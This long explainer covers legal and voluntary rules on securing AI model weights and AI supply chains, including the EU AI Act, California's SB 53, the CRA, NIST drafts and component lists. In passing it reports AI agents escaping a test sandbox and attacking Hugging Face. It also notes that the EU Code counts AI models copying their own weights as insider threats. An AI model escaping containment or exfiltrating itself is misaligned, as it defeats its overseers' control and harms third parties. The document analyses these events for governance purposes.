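Changing permissions during the task is the best choice for this manager, provided the software tracks outside text correctly. A lawyer should instead approve every message if misuse of the mailbox could cause millions of dollars of harm, despite the 21 hours this takes.

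## Meeting legal duties to protect model weights

Most of the protections described so far are voluntary, but the European Union and some American states impose some legal duties to protect the weights of the most capable models. The EU requires adequate security, while California mainly requires developers to publish their security practices and follow them.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a conventional model takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

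6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models, and from August 2027 for models already on sale in the EU when the duties began.

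According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and fine providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, as the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, pointed out in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

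### The attackers named in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't define "adequate". In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can sign to show compliance, although they may show it in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

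An earlier version, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), used RAND's scale. It asked signatories to stop well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", and encouraged SL4 or above for companies that expected attacks by states. The drafters specified a level because respondents wanted something more concrete, and they expected comments on it. A sample compliance document by METR, apparently based on a later draft, still called for "at least RAND SL3 security goals". In its August 2025 sample, METR (2025) referred only to protecting against "threat actors".

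The final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has each signatory write its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. This description almost exactly matches RAND's SL3 attacker, but the final text drops the SL3 label and no longer requires signatories to match RAND's recommendations for that level, such as letting at most 20 people copy the weights.

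The Security Goal must also cover insiders, which the Code defines to include senior managers, senior researchers, and AI models that try to copy their own weights. Anthropic's 2025 standard left out employees who could access systems that process weights, and a signatory could hardly repeat that exclusion in its Security Goal. The Code does not name states. It covers them only as "other expected threat actors", so the provider decides whether to expect them, taking its model's abilities into account.

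An appendix pairs security objectives with measures. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They check who and what has access at least every six months. They also screen staff who might obtain access, limit how much data interfaces can return, isolate running models and look for signs of tampering in training data. A signatory can replace a listed measure if it explains how the alternative achieves the same objective.

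Some requirements became weaker between the second draft and the final text. The draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text requires regular outside reviews only "as appropriate" and "if internal expertise is inadequate". The draft also protected unreleased algorithmic insights, while the final list of controls concentrates on the weights.

### The Commission's first information requests

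The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests that other reports treated as one. The first, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The second, which covered weight security, asked an undisclosed number of providers about independent evaluations, monitoring after release, and security against physical, human and AI-related risks.

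Mondaq dates the EU's information requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. She said competition might lead some companies to release products without testing them enough.

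The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the EU's requests for information as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one is not evidence of a violation. But the European Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. A Commission implementing regulation describes how it may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

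### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

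SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require outside security audits. A developer with weak but accurately described protections could comply, though customers and journalists could read the description. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers a theft before anyone misuses the model would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

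New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the final version relies on published frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken up regulating frontier developers in SB 315. A company working in several states has to compare how each state defines a covered developer and a reportable incident before relying on one document for all of them.

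Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord goes further than California on audits, but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty.

### Export control of weights

Export law restricts who may receive a technology, whether or not the owner protects it well. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first American rule to control model weights specifically. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the US and certain allied countries. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models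 less capable than the best published model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The department took a different approach in June 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those it employed. His letter cited technologies essential to national security, and the two sides disagreed about a flaw in the models' safeguards. Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily identify which ones were foreign nationals. The suspension evidently ended within weeks, since Hugging Face's staff tried a Fable model while investigating the July intrusion.

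The directive was much broader than the 2025 rule because it covered using a model as well as possessing its weights. It was also much less predictable, because a company could check in advance whether it had passed the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but could not have planned for a letter that arrived three days after a launch. Developers now have a practical reason to record the nationality of everyone who can use or administer an unreleased model, although doing so makes recruitment and research harder.

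| Rule | Who must act | Main requirement for weights | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adequate security | Since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 for new models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish security practices and follow them | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
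| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and an external auditor | Signed September 2026 | None |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Exporters of closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Obtain a licence | Dropped before most duties began | Not enforced |

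### How a developer demonstrates compliance

A signatory of the EU Code writes a framework describing its general methods and a report on each model explaining why the risks are acceptable. It gives the AI Office the model report by the time the model goes on sale, normally without redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

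A laboratory's case for its security begins with a statement of the threats it must defend against. Suppose its model can break into hardened networks. Its Security Goal would name a team of ten professionals with €1 million, the laboratory's own staff and the model itself. It should also name state agencies, because they would want such a model. The laboratory then has to explain which controls would stop each attacker and how those controls compare with outside guidance. The Code cites RAND's report as an example of such guidance, and that citation is all it retains of the SL3 benchmark.

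Tests come next, but a handful of them gives the case only limited support. If four independent teams, each with the full €1 million, tried to steal the weights and failed, the laboratory would have spent €4 million, and the upper limit on attackers' success rate would still be 53 percent at 95 percent confidence. Twelve failures would lower that limit to 22 percent. Testers therefore also need to examine individual controls, for example by trying to copy a decoy file the size of the weights out of the building.

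The laboratory must also be ready to report incidents. The Code allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor detection has longer after an incident to report it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by 25 July, 16 days after the agents left their test environment.

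OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its section on weights closely follows the headings of the Code's appendix. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) similarly combines the California and EU frameworks in one document.

| Part of the case | What OpenAI publishes | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider can't verify |
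|---|---|---|---|
| Threat statement | An aim to prevent unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise | That the security section names insiders but no class of outside attacker | Which outside attackers, if any, the report to the AI Office names |
| Controls | Encryption, approval by several people, logging, rate limits, restricted outgoing traffic | That these correspond to measures in the Code | Whether they cover every copy, and how many exceptions there are |
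| Tests | Red teaming, penetration tests, vulnerability scans | Findings that outside researchers publish | The budget, scope and results of OpenAI's own tests |
| Incident reporting | A response plan and a promise to meet legal deadlines | Incidents that the company or a victim discloses | Incidents that nobody noticed or that OpenAI judged not reportable |
| Outside audit | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification | That a certificate exists and what it covers | The auditor's detailed evidence |

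ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks, and a SOC 2 Type II audit examines whether its stated controls operated over a period of months. Both are useful, but neither establishes that ten professionals with €1 million would fail to steal the weights. An accurate list of controls doesn't establish this either. OpenAI's framework mentions isolated model execution with restricted outgoing traffic, but in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox through a service that the company had deliberately allowed.

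An audit of weight security would have to start by comparing the register of copies with the copies on the machines, and trace every person and program that can read each one. The auditor would then try to bypass the controls and publish at least the scope of the work and the number of serious findings. No such audit of a leading laboratory appears to be public.

### Whether a few large developers hold the dangerous models

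The thresholds in these laws are based on the assumption that few companies have models dangerous enough to need strict protection. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

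They favor a narrow scope because the Act's systemic risks are specific to the most advanced abilities. Imposing expensive controls on a company whose model adds nothing to what anyone can download would make little sense. Each model also gets less supervision as the number of models grows. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people at the office work on AI safety. With 15 providers, there would be two to three of them for each provider, but with 200 models, each person would have to follow five. The chairs wanted 100 staff in the safety unit alone.

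RUSI calls the focus on closed frontier models "closed model myopia". It argues that supporting software and the operator's skill matter a great deal, and that published models have come much closer to the frontier in cyber tests.

The assumption is still reasonable for theft, because a thief gains most from a new model that nobody can download, and few companies have one. But it is a poor basis for estimating the total danger, because a smaller developer can publish a model that helps attackers without anyone stealing it. More companies also hold copies than develop the models, since cloud providers and testing partners may have them. The Code deals with this indirectly by requiring the provider to account for every location where copies are kept.

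### Whether theft of the file is the main way to lose capability

The EU appendix and SB 53 focus on the weights because anyone who copies them gets the model's full abilities in one step, without the provider's safeguards. Weights are also files stored in specific places, so rules about them are easier to write and check than rules about ideas.

No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights has become public since 2024, although a successful state operation might well stay secret. Most of the known losses in that period happened in other ways. Distillers collected millions of answers through ordinary interfaces, a Google engineer copied research documents, and the microphone at OpenAI could have recorded unpublished methods. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

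These cases mean that a company can satisfy the most specific rules and still lose much of its advantage. Protecting the file remains just as important, because stolen weights give a rival the original model rather than the imitation it would get through distillation. Restoring the second draft's protection of unpublished methods would close part of the gap, but it would involve the state in questions such as which researchers may talk to each other. The American directive of June 2026 dealt with use directly, and as a result every customer lost access.

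RUSI similarly objects that concern about access to frontier models may distract from basic measures such as sound authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. Several of the 2026 intrusions support this, since they depended on excessive permissions or credentials that nobody had revoked.

### Whether companies can judge their own security

Under the Code, a company decides which attackers to defend against, which controls to use, and whether it has enough expertise to do without outside reviewers. There are good reasons for some of this freedom. The company knows its systems best, and the Code's second draft warned that a fixed list of safety measures could become outdated or even counterproductive. Publishing a precise standard could also help attackers anticipate a company's defenses.

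The events of July 2026 are strong evidence against relying on this judgement alone. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, and Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies have more security specialists than almost any other AI developer, yet both overlooked tests that turned out to be dangerous. The companies also bear only part of the harm that a stolen model could cause.

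The Commission has to find a poor judgement before it can correct it. It is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't depend solely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These are meant for examining models, so they will help to establish how dangerous a stolen model would be, but not whether it could be stolen. To establish that, officials would need to inspect the company's systems or rely on someone who has. RUSI notes that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that even for outside evaluators, the Code does not define "appropriate access".

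A minimum requirement for outside testing would keep most of the flexibility. A company could still choose its controls, but at least once a year an independent team with the same resources as the attacker described in the Code would try to defeat them. At €1 million a test, this would be a small expense for any company the rules are meant to cover.

### Whether protection should end at publication

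The Code's security duty ends when a model's weights are "publicly available for download" or securely deleted. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. The January 2025 export rule had similar exemptions. These exemptions make sense if the goal is secrecy, and RAND likewise sees no value in guarding copies of published weights.

Comparing a closed model with published ones is difficult because the closed model may be worse at writing and mathematics but better at finding software flaws, and the Code doesn't say how to weigh one ability against another. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if a published model is at least as good at every dangerous task. If published models trail by four to six months, the legal duty to protect a new model could end within half a year, even though the same machines still hold customers'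 data and a stronger successor.

A provider might also publish a model's weights to avoid the cost of securing them. The Code limits this by requiring the provider to judge the systemic risks acceptable before it releases a model in any form. The provider has to get that judgement right the first time, because nobody can recall published weights.

The wording also doesn't specify whose publication of the weights ends the duty, so on a literal reading it would end if a thief posted them online. Controls on that file would be pointless by then, but the developer would still have to report the theft within five days and protect every version the thief did not take.

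## Meeting the rules on supply chains and system security

Few companies train models large enough to fall under the rules on weights, but many build products from other people's data, packages and models. Some EU rules for this wider group are already binding, and others start in 2027 or 2028. Most British and American documents are voluntary unless a customer writes them into a contract.

### Article 15 of the AI Act and its unfinished standard

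Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside it. The text, given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. It names five problems that providers must address where appropriate:

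- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components used in training
- adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model itself

The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in an email fits the description of adversarial examples fairly well. A separate paragraph covers accidental errors and faults. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, a model's outputs can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker, so a provider has to test for both attacks and accidental faults.

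These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

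Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of security, so providers need a standard that defines what that means. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one, *prEN 18282*. For each of the five problems, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It also has a short section on generative models and covers testing, including which events in a system's life should trigger new tests. A provider that can't reasonably use a given technique may substitute another if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

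The draft leaves conventional security, such as patching servers and protecting passwords, to other standards. A company could therefore follow the draft closely and still have its credentials stolen by a malicious package.

National standards bodies received the draft for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027, which would give providers less than 11 months before the first deadline. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard that passes this stage can skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The standard will be voluntary, but if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers.

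### Reporting exploited flaws in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that can exchange data and that a company supplies commercially in the EU, even free of charge. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report both actively exploited flaws and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the duty covers products sold before that date, and manufacturers must also tell affected users.

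According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

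Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a hijacked release channel counts as a severe incident. Attackers captured the gateway package LiteLLM twice in 2026. If its maker counts as a manufacturer under the Act and became aware of the second attack when PyPI withdrew the release at 13:23 UTC on 21 October, its early warning would have been due by the same time on 22 October and its notification by the same time on 24 October. The attackers were testing stolen credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, so even an early warning sent on time could have reached other countries' response teams too late to protect the first victims.

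A manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, however serious it is. A developer whose models find 300 such flaws in its own products in a weekend can fix them without reporting them. This is sensible because a central store of unpatched flaws would be very useful to a thief. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that an event has happened, so a company that investigates slowly may report later, although under the Commission's guidance it should assess signs of trouble as soon as possible.

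Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the website that receives the reports, which is run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer chooses which national response team receives its report first, and may have to resubmit if it chooses the wrong one. Programs can't file reports directly yet, so staff must fill in a form for each event while attacks proceed at machine speed.

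The CRA may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026), software that runs remotely isn't necessarily a product under the Act, but an installed app is, and so is any remote processing its maker designed for it. The Act gives stewards, organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, until 11 December 2027 to start reporting.

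The CRA's main security requirements begin on the same day. Manufacturers will then have to keep a machine-readable list of a product's components, called a bill of materials. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the manufacturer chose directly. Manufacturers don't have to publish it.

### British and American guidance

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old data and models. Developers who follow the code record the web address and collection date of public training data, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. They also publish hashes of the model components they share and justify any use of a poorly documented component. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, turned the code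 into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. This makes the code easier to cite in contracts outside the UK, but CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard, prEN 18282, for Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

In the United States, the main general guidance is still a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject into three areas: protecting the AI systems an organisation uses ("secure"), using AI to protect its networks ("defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("thwart"). The third area applies even to companies that use no AI, since they could still receive, for example, a fake video call from their chief executive.

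The draft applies these areas to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, whose six functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In examples from Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, an organisation would inventory its models, agents, data and keys, along with their permissions, under "identify". Under "protect", it would give AI systems their own identities and restrict agents from running arbitrary code. The draft ranks outcomes by priority but doesn't prescribe how to achieve them.

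NIST's page for the profile now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order didn't change documents already issued or the technologies that federal law covers. The published draft therefore keeps its old title, so it helps to search for both names when looking for the guidance. NIST closed public comments in January 2026 and lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, thinks regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat the profile as a benchmark anyway.

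The American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI published more specific advice on AI data security in May 2025, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They identify three dangers: a compromised data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and drift, a gradual change in the data a working system receives. They recommend steps such as recording where data came from, checking hashes, signing revisions, encrypting data and deleting it securely. The advice is not binding, and much of it is hard to apply to a general web crawl.

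### China's requirements

China's rules are more often binding. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that serve the public to use training data and base models from lawful sources. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to research that a company never offers to the public.

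The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 recommends that developers sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is unlawful or harmful. The "T" means the standard is voluntary, but a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it. This sampling test is meant to catch forbidden content and is nearly useless against a backdoor. In a source of 10,000 documents, 250 poisoned ones make up only 2.5 percent, which is under the limit, and a poisoned note about a routine server repair wouldn't count as unlawful anyway.

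China's rules on software flaws, in force since 2021, require makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Unlike the CRA, they require this even without evidence that someone has exploited the flaw. They also forbid people to pass details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw before users have a fix, so a company selling in both China and the EU should decide in advance who reports what to whom.

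### What binds and what buyers can require

| Rule or guidance | Legal status at the end of 2026 | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems |
| prEN 18282 | Voluntary, still a draft | The same providers |
| CRA reporting | Binding since September 2026 | Makers of connected products |
| CRA security requirements and component lists | Binding from December 2027 | Makers of connected products |
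| UK code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| NIST profile | Voluntary, still a draft | Any organisation |
| CISA and NSA advice on AI data | Voluntary | Organisations that train or run AI |
| China's Interim Measures and flaw-reporting rules | Binding | Public AI services and makers of network products |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | Public AI services |
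| A buyer's security terms | Binding on a supplier that signs them | Suppliers |

A buyer can make any of the voluntary documents binding on a supplier by putting it in the contract. Useful terms include a new component list with every release, notice of a compromise within 24 hours, and a named person to answer questions about it. A hospital group that spends millions with a supplier may get all of this, but a small firm that accepts standard terms will probably get none of it.

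### A bill of materials for a small assistant

A conventional software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to other components, as well as who compiled the list and when. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaces a 2021 American list of minimum contents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* says that the new version also applies to AI software and hosted services, and that buyers should ask for SBOMs.

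An AI system also has parts that an ordinary package list would miss, such as its pretrained model and the data used to tune it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) therefore published extra minimum elements for AI, for use alongside the general ones. These are voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests they could help companies meet some duties under the AI Act.

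Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers employees' questions about travel expenses. The company tunes an open model on its own examples and uses LiteLLM to pass difficult questions to a larger hosted model. It installs the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026. The table is a simplified list for this invented assistant.

| Component | Supplier and source | Version | Hash | Built from or dependent on | What the company can't see |
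|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 8 billion weights | Original maker's account on a model-sharing site | Exact revision, downloaded 3 August | Recorded | Maker's data and training code | Most of the training data |
| Tuning dataset, 6,000 examples | Staff wrote 4,500, a contractor wrote 1,500 | Version 4, 20 August | Recorded | Expense policy, old help requests | Tools the contractor used |
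| Tuned model | The company | Version 2, 1 September | Recorded | The two components above | Behaviour that its tests missed |
| LiteLLM package | LiteLLM project, from PyPI | 1.107.0, installed 21 October | Recorded | Other packages, listed separately | Whether an intruder ordered the release |
| Hosted model | Outside provider, under contract | Provider's model name, checked 21 October | None available | Provider's weights and software | Nearly everything behind the interface |

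The third row is easy to forget, but it lets the company trace a problem forwards. If someone reports that the contractor's examples were poisoned, the company can follow the list from the dataset to the tuned model and then to the assistant. The last row is the weakest because the provider could change the model without changing its name.

### What the list does when an official release is malicious

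Suppose the same company has 300 applications and hears that LiteLLM 1.107.0 is malicious. Without component lists, checking every application at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, or ten hours if ten people share the work. With up-to-date lists, one search takes minutes. Staff might find that 12 applications use LiteLLM and that three of them installed the malicious version, so they can disconnect those three first.

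The response then depends on which credentials the malware could reach. An ordinary component list doesn't include credentials, but the broader inventory in the NIST draft would, because it covers keys and permissions. If each of the three applications had 15 credentials and replacing each took ten minutes, one person would need seven and a half hours to replace them all, and three people would need two and a half. The attackers began testing stolen credentials four and a half hours after the theft, so three people could finish before then if the warning came within two hours of the theft.

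The list wouldn't have stopped the installation. A program usually compiles it from what the installer has already chosen or installed, and every entry for LiteLLM would have looked right because the release was official. A listing tool written in Python and run in the same environment would also have launched the malware.

A list could help prevent an installation only if a program checked it first and could block the installation. Such a program could have rejected LiteLLM's October container image because its build records contained the wrong repository name. A company that stored the list without checking it would have installed the malware.

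### Whether suppliers know their own components

Component lists depend on suppliers knowing what they use, including indirect dependencies. Under the CRA's minimum, a product built on the agent framework CrewAI could list CrewAI and leave out the LiteLLM package that CrewAI depends on.

Gaps in reporting also accumulate along the supply chain. If each supplier reports 90 percent of the components it takes from others, a component four levels down has only a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of appearing in the buyer's list. Software can fill many of these gaps by scanning the finished product, but it can't scan a pretrained model for the documents it was trained on, and the model's maker may not have kept full records.

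The AI Act will require written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. But it exempts people who publish free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. That is fair to volunteers, who shouldn't owe paperwork to every company that downloads their code, but it leaves the provider to investigate many of its most widely used packages itself.

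### Whether a known origin means a component is safe

Under much of the guidance on data and components, organisations should record where each came from, but LiteLLM's October release had a correct record of origin and was still malicious. In the invented assistant's case, the company likewise knows which contractor wrote 1,500 examples but not whether any of them contain a trigger.

Knowing a component's origin rules out some attacks, including fake repositories and files altered after publication. A buyer can reasonably refuse components of unknown origin, provided it still tests and isolates those of known origin.

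### Whether buyers can act on the documents

A company with 300 applications of 400 components each has 120,000 entries. If 1 percent match a published flaw, staff face 1,200 alerts, which take 400 hours to examine at 20 minutes each. Suppliers can reduce this work by stating which flaws attackers can't reach in their products, but buyers then have to trust the statement. The entries for models and data raise a different problem, because there is no catalogue of poisoned datasets comparable to the large, well-established catalogues of flawed software.

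Even a buyer who finds a serious problem may have few choices. It can remove a package or cancel a key, but it can't patch a hosted model, and moving to another provider may take months. Contracts offer limited protection. If one caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees of $20,000 and a breach costs the buyer $500,000, the buyer recovers at most 4 percent. Small buyers would probably gain more from waiting three days before installing new releases than from collecting documents they don't have time to read.

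### Whether a yearly review is often enough

Certificates and supplier questionnaires often follow a yearly cycle, whereas a coding agent may change a product's components several times a day. If components change at random times, r times a day on average, and the company updates its list every T days, the chance that the list is wrong at a random moment is:

P = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

With two changes a day, a list compiled yearly is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, one compiled weekly 93 percent, one compiled daily 57 percent and one compiled hourly 4 percent. Compiling a new list automatically at every build is better still, and so is compiling one at every start for tools that fetch their dependencies then, as the one at FutureSearch did.

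Some of the documents allow for this. The British code asks developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and prEN 18282 ties testing to events in a system's life. But a small package update may not look major to anyone. The guidance also has to change without becoming impossible to follow. The *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, lists the profile's stability over time among the themes participants raised.

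Slower reviews still suit things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release and which old keys still work, but once a year is too infrequent even for these. The exposed key that began the October attack on LiteLLM stayed valid for 136 days before the attackers used it. A yearly review on a random date would have had a 37 percent chance of falling within that period, while a monthly check of every key on the cancellation list would have had at least four chances to find the key.
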